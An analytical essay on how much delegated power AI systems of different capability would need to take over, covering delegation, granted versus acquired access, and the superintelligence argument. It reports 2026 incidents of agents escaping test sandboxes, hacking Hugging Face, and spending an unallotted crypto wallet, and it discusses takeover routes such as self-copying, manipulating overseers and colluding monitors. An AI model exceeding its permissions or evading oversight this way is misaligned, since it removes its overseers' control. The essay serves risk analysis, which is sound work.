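# How much delegated power AI systems would need in order to take over, at different levels of capability

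## The question and the ideas behind it

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems would irreversibly seize control from humanity. None has happened, and researchers disagree about whether one ever will. Part of the disagreement is about the power that people give AI systems voluntarily. People already use AI systems to write software, answer customers and place trades. How many such jobs would AI systems need to hold, and how important would those jobs have to be, before a takeover attempt could succeed?

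Writers on AI risk have argued that AI systems could take over in two imagined cases that differ widely in capability and delegated power. In the first, a single system far more intelligent than any human runs on one company's servers. Its operators have given it an internet connection and some research problems, but it has no bank account, robots or staff. In the second, millions of systems, each about as able as a skilled office worker, already run companies, balance electricity grids and fly military drones, because the people in charge found them cheaper or faster than human workers. The single system would have to rely on what it could work out for itself, while the millions of systems would rely largely on the positions they already held.

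The central claim is that the more capable an AI system is, the less power people need to have given it before it could take over. In the strong form of this claim, a superintelligent system could take over with almost no delegated power, while systems of roughly human ability could do so only if they already ran much of the economy, the state or the military. The claim is only about whether a system could take over, not whether it would want to.

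### What the terms mean

In a takeover, as Bales (2024) uses the term in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, AI systems actively seize power and people lose it as a result. It would be a takeover, for example, if the AI systems running the armed forces of the major powers stopped taking orders from any human and held enough weapons, factories and power stations that no one could force them to obey. Bales distinguishes takeover from two similar cases, one in which a group of people uses AI systems to seize power for themselves, and another in which AI makes the world so complicated that nobody can steer it any more.

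How much people would have to lose is less settled. Bales distinguishes three losses: "domination", in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do; "incapacitation", in which people can no longer build decent lives; and "disenfranchisement", in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Permanent disenfranchisement is enough for a takeover as defined here, even if people go on living comfortably. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, uses a stricter standard, under which "defeat" means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed definitions of the related term "loss of control" and found that they differ even on whether humans might later get control back. Their own most severe category,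 "strict" loss of control, covers events that end in human extinction. An attack that killed everyone and left the AI systems without electricity would belong in that category but would not be a takeover, because nothing would be in control afterwards.

The answer depends on what counts as a takeover. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain an extreme amount of power, and that the case for expecting them to gain that much is speculative.

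*Capability* means how well an AI system can plan, invent, persuade, hack and carry out long tasks, regardless of what people have put it in charge of. *Human-level AI* can do about what a skilled person working at a computer can do. The Cold Takes essay uses nearly the same standard, describing a system that has no body but can do anything a person working remotely could do. A system that could fully replace a company's remote accountants, programmers and lawyers would qualify. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including virology, military strategy and negotiation. Chess programs can beat every grandmaster but are not superintelligent, because they can only play chess.

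The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for a project or an AI system to achieve "complete world domination". Joe Carlsmith quotes the definition in a 2025 essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power. He observes that the classic arguments often rely on the slightly stronger assumption that an AI could take over so easily, and by so many different routes, that it need not worry about failing.

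The usual historical example is the American monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945, which shows how hard such an advantage is to recognise. In an online reading group on Bostrom's book (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Katja Grace added that even if the United States could have done it, a small group inside the country would have found it hard. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale recounts that senior American officers argued for a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Pimpale therefore defines the advantage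 as having both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. Only ability matters for judging whether a takeover could succeed.

*Delegation* is the authority, access and functions that people have handed to AI systems. Systems with a great deal of it are called *embedded*. Stix and colleagues break delegation down into an AI system's deployment context (what it is for and where it runs), its affordances (the means it has of affecting the world) and its permissions (what it may do with those means). For example, a system might help to run a regional electricity grid. Its context is the grid's control room, and its affordance is a live connection to the switches. Its permission might be to recommend that an engineer disconnect a line, or to disconnect the line without asking. The software could be identical in both cases, but the second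 involves much more delegation.

If the system stole a password from the engineer, it would gain power but not delegated power, because nobody gave it the password. The claim about superintelligence depends on this difference, since such a system would start with little delegated power and end up with much more power than it was given.

The *delegation threshold* is the smallest amount of delegation at which AI systems of a given capability would have a stated chance of taking over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human-level systems would have a one-in-ten chance of success if they ran half of the world's power grids and military drones, and a smaller chance if they ran less. Their threshold for a one-in-ten chance would then be half, and their threshold for even odds would be higher. The definition has to include the chance because "could take over" might mean either that an attempt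 would almost certainly work or only that it might. Carlsmith insists on the same distinction.

Two existing ideas are similar to the threshold. Carlsmith describes "global vulnerability conditions", in which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to seek it, because people succeed in restricting what the systems can do, or through some mix of the two. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have acquired, or could acquire by themselves, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once something sets it off. Both ideas describe a dangerous situation, and the threshold adds a measure of how much delegation it took to get there.

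### The chart

A chart can show the argument. The horizontal axis is the capability of AI systems, from human-level on the left to superintelligence on the right. The vertical axis is how much power is delegated to them, from none at the bottom to nearly all at the top. A line across the chart marks the delegation threshold at each level of capability. In situations on or above the line, a takeover attempt has at least the stated chance of working, and below it the chance is lower. The claim is that the line starts high on the left and falls almost to zero on the right.

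The millions of office-worker systems sit at the upper left of this chart, and the lone system with an internet connection sits at the lower right. The world can cross the line by moving right, if AI systems improve but keep the same jobs, or by moving up, if the same systems are given more to run. It will probably do some of both.

The claim that more capable AI systems would need less delegated power to take over is close to true by definition. If everything else stays fixed, a more capable system can do whatever a less capable one would have done, so it cannot need more delegation. People can reasonably dispute how steeply the required power falls as capability increases and whether it gets anywhere near zero.

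The more resources a group starts with, the smaller the gain in productivity it would need to outcompete the rest of the world. The discussion in Grace includes a rough estimate that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase. That comes to ten trillion dollars' worth of effective effort, which a group starting with a trillion dollars could reach with a tenfold increase. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a 10,000-fold increase would still leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. Another reader thought the requirement too strict, because a project could aim at a small and well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armed forces, or could steal what others produce. Christiano's point would raise the required increase and the other reader's would lower it, but in both cases a group with more resources would still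 need a smaller increase.

The chart simplifies by treating delegation and capability as single quantities. Delegating customer service to a million chatbots may matter less than delegating control of a few missile batteries, and a system might be brilliant at hacking but bad at persuasion. The height of the line also depends on whom the AI systems would have to overcome. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short encyclopedia entry, notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might be inadequate today.

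Carlsmith argues that the first superintelligent system would arrive in a world that already had many somewhat weaker AI systems. Some of these would have spent a long time improving computer security and might be monitoring the new system. If the weaker systems stayed on the human side, they would raise the threshold for takeover, but if they joined the superintelligent system, they would bring all the power that people had delegated to them. Carlsmith thinks humanity may well be able to prevent any single AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but that this would depend on other powerful AI systems, which makes it much harder to avoid being vulnerable to all of them at once.

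### Where the two ends of the line come from

The argument about superintelligence is the older of the two. Pimpale traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, and that the cycle could leave humans far behind. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s. From about 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, warned that the process might take only days or hours. The best-known version of the argument is in Bostrom's book, which describes a superintelligent system with "cognitive superpowers", including hacking, manipulating people, generating wealth and inventing weapons. Nearly all of these are ways of getting resources that nobody handed over, so on this argument the system would need very little delegated power to take over.

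That picture depends partly on speed. If a system goes from human level to superintelligence within days, the world has no time to prepare and no rival is close behind. Pimpale expects AI built like today's language models to take months or years to make the same advance. Several projects might then be advancing at the same time, which would make it less likely that any one of them gains a decisive advantage.

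The human-level end comes from later writing and is stated most clearly in the Cold Takes essay. Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could still win by having greater numbers and more resources. By default, he expects companies and governments to spread such systems throughout the economy, with direct control of many robots and weapons, but he does not think this spread is strictly necessary. The stronger claim that human-level systems could win *only* from such positions therefore goes further than the essay does.

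Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, had already described two similar scenarios. In one, a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle most kinds of mental work, gains power through technological breakthroughs and seizes control of the world. In the other, several AGIs with harmful goals accumulate influence until they are more powerful than humans and the well-behaved AI systems together. Ngo treats these as alternatives, and expects the outcome to depend on factors such as the speed of AI development and how tightly people constrain deployment. Bales comes closer to combining them, giving three reasons why a bid for power might succeed: AI systems would be numerous, they would be capable, and people would already have delegated a great deal to them. Bales does not try to say how much of one could make up for a lack of another, which is what the slope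 of the line is a guess at.

### Why the slope matters

At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents, meaning they carry out long tasks on their own, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. On the chart, they match or beat skilled people at a good deal of computer work, though unevenly, and fall short of superintelligence.

The line's shape to the right of that point determines where danger would first show. If the line stays high for a long way, AI systems could become much more capable without being able to take over. The main thing to monitor would then be how much control people give them, including how many drones they fly, which grids they run, and whether a human still has to approve orders. If the line instead drops steeply soon after human level, a new system could cross it inside the laboratory that built it, before it had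 any customers. Adoption figures would look normal, and only tests of the system's capabilities would give any warning.

How much delegated power a system would need to take over also affects what people can do about the risk. Stix and colleagues advise governments and companies to concentrate for now on deployment contexts, affordances and permissions, because nobody yet understands well enough which capabilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control. Limiting permissions is good protection against systems that would need a lot of delegated power, since it keeps them well short of that amount, but it achieves much less against systems that would need almost none. Stix and colleagues partly acknowledge this, warning that highly advanced systems might manipulate their users into granting permissions that they should have refused.

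## Access that is given to AI systems and access that they obtain themselves

An AI system may be able to obtain more access than people have allowed it, for instance by finding a password or persuading an employee to help. An estimate of how much power people would have to hand over before a takeover could succeed therefore has to distinguish the access they give AI systems from the access the systems obtain themselves.

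### The parts of delegation

Deployment context, one of the three parts that Stix and colleagues distinguish, combines an environment with a use, because neither is enough on its own to show how high the stakes are. An AI system that transcribes archived documents for an army and another that helps the same army choose targets share an environment, but only the targeting system works in what Stix and colleagues call a "high-stakes" context. In such a context, a malfunction would probably do severe harm, and the surroundings are so complex, and leave so little time to respond, that one failure can quickly set off others. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research.

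To do much, an AI system needs both an affordance, such as a connection to a website, and the matching permission, such as permission to post there. Some permissions weaken supervision as a side effect. For example, a system that is allowed to run any code on a machine can do so without its overseer knowing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by an international team, uses a slightly different list: criticality, access and permissions. Access means the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, so it is nearly the same as affordances. "Permissions" means the same in both lists. Criticality is the importance of the systems that the AI interacts with, so an AI system with a minor job can rate highly if the job brings it into contact with something important.

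Neither list has an entry for *human dependence*, meaning how much disruption it would cause to switch the system off. Stix and colleagues come close when they rate loss-of-control events by how hard the harm is to interrupt, and they mention that stopping an AI system might require shutting down or replacing critical servers. In one scenario they review, an AI system locks administrators out of vital infrastructure. People eventually take the systems offline, but recovery is slow, and meanwhile hospitals and ports barely function. Dependence deserves its own entry because it can grow while everything else stays the same. If a power company's engineers retire and nobody replaces them, the AI system that balances the grid has the same connections and permissions as before, but the company can no longer turn it off without disrupting the power supply.

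The table applies these measures to three invented agents at one power company.

| | Billing agent | Repair agent | Grid agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Answers questions about bills | Sends crews to faults | Matches supply to demand |
| Criticality | Low | Moderate | High |
| Affordances, or access | Customer records and email | Fault reports and crew rosters | Live connection to switches and generators |
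| Permissions | Small refunds without approval | Assigning crews, but not cutting power to a line | Disconnecting lines without approval |
| Human dependence | Customers wait longer for answers | Repairs slow down for some days | Blackouts, unless trained engineers can step in |

The billing agent has little delegated power on any of these measures. But if its computer shares a network with the control room, an agent good enough at hacking could get from one to the other. The table would be the same whether or not the agent could do this.

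### Granted and acquired access

*Granted access* is the resources and permissions that people deliberately gave an AI system. *Acquired access* is what the system obtained without being given it. A few cases are hard to classify. If a system tricks a manager into approving wider permissions, the manager approves them deliberately, but a less persuasive system would not have received them, so it makes more sense to count them as acquired. Passwords that someone left in public by mistake also count as acquired, although collecting them takes much less skill than breaking into a guarded system.

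The claim that a superintelligence would need little delegated power is only about the access people grant it, not the access it obtains itself. Suppose a takeover requires R units of access, and a system can turn each unit it is granted into m units, including the original. A high m is part of what makes a system capable in the sense that matters here. If people grant the system G units, it ends up with m × G, so the smallest sufficient grant is R ÷ m. If R were 1,000, a number invented for illustration, a system that could add only a quarter to what it received (m = 1.25) would need a grant of 800 units, while one that could multiply its access by 200 would need 5.

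The claim refers to *almost* no delegated power because a system with no access to anything would have nothing to multiply, however capable it was. In practice, m would vary with how well people had protected the neighbouring systems. It would probably fall as the easy targets ran out, since stealing login details is easier than seizing power stations. Carlsmith describes an AI's options as the product of its capabilities, its environment and its picture of the world. On that account, the same internet connection could give a strong system far more ways to gain power than a weak one.

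### Two definitions that include both kinds

The "state of vulnerability" described by Stix and colleagues includes access that an AI system has obtained "through humans or independently", as well as access that it could still obtain by itself. They write that people can create this state by giving an advanced system a critical role with broad permissions, perhaps because they misjudge the system or because competitors have already done so. AI systems can also create it, for instance by exploiting security flaws to reach resources that nobody intended them to have.

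Carlsmith says a vulnerability condition exists if AI systems would have options that give them a non-trivial chance of seizing power when people make no active effort to restrict those options, as might happen with a very careless developer. The condition is "global" when the power at stake is that of humanity as a whole. Carlsmith uses a separate term, "vulnerability to motivations", for cases in which people have accepted that their security measures would fail. For example, a developer might know that its AI could break out and copy itself elsewhere, and rely on the AI not wanting to.

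These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same system. A superintelligence in a well-guarded laboratory, which researchers can question only through a single terminal, would meet Carlsmith's definition, because only the guarding keeps it from having the dangerous options a careless developer would have given it. It is less clear whether society would be in a state of vulnerability. The system has not acquired enough access, and could not do so alone if the guarding is good, but Stix and colleagues also say that safeguards may restrain a dangerous system after society has entered that state.

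Stix and colleagues also count harms less severe than a takeover. Their definition of loss of control includes "bounded" events, such as an AI system escalating a war, which people could eventually contain at great cost. The cause can be an ordinary fault in a system with no goals of its own that conflict with people's. Such a fault could black out a continent, but it would be unlikely to leave the AI system in control of the grid afterwards. A society could therefore enter their state of vulnerability well before AI systems had enough access for a takeover.

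Carlsmith's definition covers groups of AI systems as well as single ones. Adding up what each system in a group could do alone with the power delegated to it can underestimate what they could do together. For example, an AI system whose only job is to watch another for signs of misbehaviour may have hardly any dangerous options of its own, but if it approves misbehaviour that it should have reported, the other system gains many more options.

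Both definitions could fit a world where governments had put AI systems in charge of their armies and a world where a single AI system in a laboratory could hack into the armies' computers. These two worlds would be far apart on a chart of capability against delegation.

### Hard cases

The parts of delegation are easiest to measure when someone has written them down, as a company does when it sets an agent's permissions, but the written record can badly understate them. In an example from Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI risk, an AI system officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. The system has no permissions, and its only access is a few conversations with executives, yet it in effect runs the company. Because delegation includes the functions that people have handed over, this system has a lot of it. How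 often people overrule the system would be a better measure than its permissions.

Even so, an adviser's power is less useful in a takeover than the same power held directly, because people have to carry out its instructions. They might stop if it told them to do something alarming, such as handing the company's factories to another AI system. An unbroken record of good pricing advice is weak evidence of what they would do then. The adviser would have to keep each step ordinary enough for people to accept, and a more capable adviser would probably be better at this.

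An agent with wide permissions over trivial matters raises a different problem. Suppose it books a company's meeting rooms and orders its stationery without asking for approval. Counting its permissions would make it look powerful, while criticality would correctly put it near the bottom. But if its permissions include spending money, running code or opening accounts online, it could use them for much more than stationery. Bengio and colleagues make a similar comparison between a customer-service chatbot and a system with access to cloud computing, which could set up new computing resources or copy out the files that make up an AI model. A trivial job is a fair guide to a weak system's power, but a strong system's power depends more on the tools it was given for the job.

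AI companies' own research agents are the hardest case to rate. Such an agent may have no customers and no connection to a bank, a power grid or a weapon, so by the measures that fit a power company, it has little delegated power outside one firm. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, give reasons to rate it much higher. They studied an imaginary but typical AI developer, pieced together from companies' public documents and from regulations. Its agents can change its code and infrastructure, and perhaps also how it trains and tests its AI. They argue that people could gradually lose control of such a company's systems without any single dramatic failure.

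Carlucci and colleagues note that reviewers check each of an agent's code changes separately before staff accept them, so many acceptable changes could add up to weaker safeguards without anyone having approved the result. The public documents describe controls over which commands an agent may run, but do not identify who writes the rules that those controls enforce. They name someone who can widen an agent's deployment, but no one with the matching authority to narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues add that companies may have filled these gaps internally without saying so, and that their findings do not describe any particular company.

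For an agent in this position, granted and acquired access can be hard to tell apart. If it has permission to edit the file that lists its own permissions, it can add to them without breaking into anything. A measure of delegation that counted only the permissions in the file would leave out the far more important permission to change it. The agent may also influence how its company trains and monitors later AI systems, which the power company or the army could end up using.

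### What AI agents obtained in 2026

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly obtained access that nobody had given them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains the most detailed account. In July the company was testing the hacking skills of several models that had weaker safeguards than its public products. The agents ran on virtual computers that the company had tried to cut off from the internet, and agents with different tasks were supposed to work separately. They got online anyway and shared what they found on an improvised message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

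The agents ended up with much more access than they were granted, so m was well above 1. The extra access was also hard to take away. OpenAI had rebuilt the affected internal service by July 8, after an outage, and agents were back online the same day. An alert from its monitoring led to the full discovery on July 19. According to OpenAI, the agents also achieved much more by pooling their work than any of them could have alone, although they sometimes interfered with each other.

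In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet operate independently for as long as a loss of control would require. The July intrusion, which lasted days and spanned several organisations' systems, suggests this is no longer true of hacking. It is weaker evidence about seizing power, because the agents were looking for answers to test questions and lasting control of Hugging Face would have been no use to them. Some of the questions may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

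OpenAI could also still switch the agents off. It began stopping the test runs on the day of the alarm, and later locked away the main model involved and delayed other training. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), a machine-written summary from July, adds that no agents left OpenAI's network. People depended little on these agents, since stopping an experimental model set back some of the company's research and no hospital or power station relied on it.

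Other, smaller incidents show that the July incident was not isolated. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In one, an internal model got around a website's block on its request and downloaded 24 years of a government's hospital bed data. In another, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. The model's written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the owner had in effect abandoned the money. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics in June and reached non-public files as well as public ones.

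Anthropic's models also escaped from a test environment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The article says OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. If that is right, some of the access was left open by mistake rather than gained by breaking through security, and more careful operations would have prevented it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agent misbehaviour, includes 24 cases from public sources and says that most of them probably happened during real use. It warns that companies often publish too little detail to interpret a case properly.

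The known cases probably understate how often this happens. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not discover or disclose most of its 19 incidents until months afterwards, and there may be others that no one has noticed. But even many more cases like these would not show whether AI systems could acquire enough power to take over. The agents obtained data, login details, computing access and a little money. None took over a factory or a weapon, and none had to keep anything for long against people who knew what was happening and were determined to get it back. We may not be able to estimate m well for a guarded power station from its value for software with careless owners.

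The delegation threshold depends on what an AI system could obtain if it tried, and tests barely measure this when the system rarely tries. Suppose a company's newest model was better at hacking than its predecessor but broke out of a test environment much less often. The newer model would very probably be no less able to break out. It might be less inclined to try, or it might have recognised the test, which Bengio and colleagues report that AI models can sometimes do.

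## Why a superintelligent system might need little delegated power

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents turned a small grant of access into a larger one, though all they gained was the run of some computer networks. The argument about superintelligence is that a far more capable system could keep making gains of this kind until nobody was able to stop it. It has four premises:

1. The system has some channel to the world, such as an internet connection or a person who reads its answers.
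2. It can turn that channel into money, computing power and human helpers.
3. It can do so without people noticing, or faster than they can respond.
4. What it gains is enough to overpower everyone else.

If all four are true, the channel might be the only thing people had to delegate.

*Superintelligence 8*, an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thinks might matter most to an AI trying to take control. Intelligence amplification would let the system make itself more intelligent, and strategising would let it pursue distant goals against opposition. Social manipulation would let it win supporters and persuade people to release it from confinement. It could use hacking to obtain computers and money, technology research to develop weapons and means of surveillance, and economic productivity to earn income. A system need not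 start with all six, because one good enough at AI research might develop the others. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts in the open, perhaps beginning by killing the people who could oppose it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present this argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), they compare humanity at war with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The superintelligence could use undiscovered science, think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself in minutes. Their main illustration is a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, runs the copy where nobody is monitoring it, causes a pandemic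 and later invents microscopic factories that reproduce themselves. When the story starts, Sable is not yet a full superintelligence and hundreds of companies already use it, so the story describes a takeover from modest delegated power rather than from almost none.

### Whether capability turns into power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the argument as a whole. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and deny that a more capable system is automatically a more powerful one. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design, and they think these limits should exist. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes the future they expect as one in which people and organisations stay in control of advanced AI, and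 controlling it takes up a growing share of human work. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish considers the step from capability to power their central disagreement with people who worry about superintelligence.

In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander responds to the complaint that intelligence has no single scale. He grants that nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people. This is a good answer to the complaint, but it does not settle whether greater intelligence brings power, since someone can be much cleverer than everyone nearby and still have no money or allies. Alexander also suggests that AI companies with a superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. That is more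 relevant to power, because many of the outside limits on an AI system consist of people's decisions, which a capable enough system might change.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends heavily on which limits they mean. Licences, purchasing rules and liability law slow down a company that wants to sell an AI product to hospitals, but a system that was stealing access would not comply with them. Evidence that lawful products spread slowly is therefore weak evidence about how quickly a system could steal access. However, locks, audits and police forces are meant to stop rule-breakers, and a system that broke the law would need as long as anyone else to build a factory.

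Bostrom argues that a comparatively small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans their great power over the physical world. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. On this view, a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no control over what mice do. One reader in the group added that people 20,000 years ago had modern brains but few modern abilities, which came later from accumulated knowledge. Another replied that those people had still spread across the planet, as chimpanzees never did.

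*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) attributes human power to thinking combined with the culture and technology that people inherit. An AI trained on human writing would start with much of that inheritance, so it would not need thousands of years to catch up. But it would still have to gain control of factories, laboratories and institutions, which belong to people.

That may be much harder for some tasks than for others. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, treats what a system can achieve as depending on both "optimization power", roughly the skill and effort that go into a problem, and "recalcitrance", how strongly the problem resists. A superintelligence might meet hardly any resistance from badly maintained software but a great deal from a suspicious general.

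### A channel to the world

An AI with no connection to the outside world could not affect anything, but it would also be useless, so whoever builds one will connect it to something. According to Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI inside a computer could do physical harm because computers already affect the physical world through money, networks, people and machines.

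A developer could still restrict a superintelligent system to a very narrow channel. The developer might keep the system on computers with no network connection, ask it only for mathematical proofs, and have ordinary software check each proof before anyone read it. The system would then have little chance to persuade anybody, and its answers could still be valuable.

It is less certain that such an arrangement would hold. Carlsmith considers a "minimal superintelligence", one that only just qualifies as superintelligent, and guesses that it could easily hack its way out of the best containment available today. OpenAI's much weaker agents already got past a barrier of this kind in July. A system that could only write proofs would also earn far less than one that could run a customer's software, and companies already give their agents internet connections for that reason. Developers will therefore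 probably choose to make the premise true.

### Money, computing power and helpers

In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, asked the public how an AI could get from an internet-connected computer to control of substantial physical resources. Some of the readers who responded thought that stories of this kind skip the difficult parts. One wrote a parody set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone more cheaply than any human clerk, ends up doing the calculations for every big company and so takes over the world. In reality, arithmetic stopped being a way to get rich once anyone could buy a calculator. A superintelligence might likewise earn little from programming or legal advice if somewhat weaker AI systems were already selling them for almost nothing, and it would then have to earn its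 money from things that only it could do.

People might also react to its success. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* discussed an AI that came to own a large part of the world's wealth by trading shares. One thought governments would close the stock markets, or make every buyer sign paper documents in person, before they let a single trader become so dominant. In the discussion of takeover mechanisms, another reader doubted that money would buy obedience. An AI acting as a company's chief executive could negotiate a merger, but it could not order the staff to make nerve gas. Someone replied that a company like Google could buy up robot manufacturers without giving a reason, and that outsiders would make up plausible reasons on its behalf. This reply is fair for early purchases, since large companies do buy unrelated businesses without causing alarm, but it becomes weaker as the purchases grow,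 because competition authorities look hardest at the biggest firms.

If an AI system needs human helpers, it matters how persuasive it can be. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander sees no reason for persuasive ability to stop at the human level. He argues that someone who had only met the people of one village would not have predicted anyone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs, and that the best persuader in a large population may likewise be far from the best possible. In a later reply, Narayanan and Kapoor object that Alexander treats human ability as a matter of biology. They think people's abilities depend on their tools, including AI, so better AI would improve people's abilities too.

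A superintelligent system may not need superhuman persuasion to recruit human helpers. People paid for work that looks ordinary would see no conflict with their own interests, and a system that approached thousands of people could succeed with the few who were easiest to convince. Persuasion would matter more with people who guard something important, because there may be few of them and they are alert to deception.

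Computing power may be the easiest of the three to use, because software can be copied. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that an AI would have to grow into a whole civilisation before it became dangerous. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025, so they expect little delay between the first AI that could take over if it had a million copies and the first that has a million copies. The AI could use human industrial infrastructure until it had built its own, but it would depend on human maintenance workers in the meantime.

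But those 200,000 copies ran on computers that a company had provided so that they could serve its customers, so they had already been granted access to a great deal of computing power. A system confined to one small research project would have to rent or steal as much computing power before it could run that many copies.

### Staying unnoticed, or staying ahead

Kraus doubts that an AI could get this far in secret. Cheap, fast language models could read everything a more capable system writes, including its emails and stored memories. Companies could guard their models better, and laboratories their equipment. People could strengthen each obstacle that Sable gets past in the story.

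The story also assumes that people are remarkably inattentive. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no serious safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus found this implausible in 2025, and events so far support the criticism. By late 2026, companies were testing and monitoring their models, and OpenAI had published accounts of break-ins by its own agents. Those accounts also show that monitoring can be slow, since the July break-in went on for days before the company understood what its agents were doing.

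If people do notice, the system has to move faster than they do. Faster thinking speeds up only the part of the work that is thinking, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement. In their example, a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip still takes 72 minutes. Even instant travel would make the trip only three times as fast. Similarly, if a third of the work on a new technology is waiting for experiments, unlimited thinking speed can at most triple the pace.

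They argue that a better thinker would also shorten the wait. It could find the answer in old observations, replace a slow test with a quick one, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of several theories is true. Their example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and used improved methods and equipment to map most of the genome in its last two years. The project shows that clever people can remove bottlenecks, but it still took thirteen years, most of which passed before the faster methods were in use.

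Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Einstein, whose theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it on new data during the eclipse of 1919. Careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right. But Einstein is a favourable example. Kepler explained the distances of the planets by fitting geometrical solids inside one another, and that theory was wrong even though it matched the old data fairly well.

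Experiments on people and institutions are harder to speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous, and they expect societies to restrict experiments in areas such as medicine and economic policy. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that the cars' software took so long because it learned too little from each hour of driving. Future AI may learn more. It might also learn about people from ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily conversations, but a system with almost no delegated power would lack the vast number of users needed to produce such conversations.

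Some things are hard to predict no matter how well a system reasons. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions twice as accurately extends the useful forecast by two days, and measuring them a thousand times as accurately extends it by only about twenty. Narayanan and Kapoor think political forecasts are already close to a limit set by chance, and Alexander concedes that there may not be much room for improvement.

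If politics is as hard to predict far ahead as the weather, a superintelligence could not work out a takeover years in advance. It might not need to, because a system that kept correcting its plan would need only short-term forecasts. However, each correction would be another action that people might notice.

### Overpowering everyone else

Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system with several superpowers could overpower everyone almost by definition. The definition of superintelligence used here sets a lower standard, requiring only that a system be far better than the best individual humans. Such a system could be better at finding software flaws than any person and still find fewer than all the world's security teams and their tools combined. Yudkowsky and Soares also use the higher standard when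 they describe a superintelligence as "smarter than humanity collectively" (quoted in Kraus).

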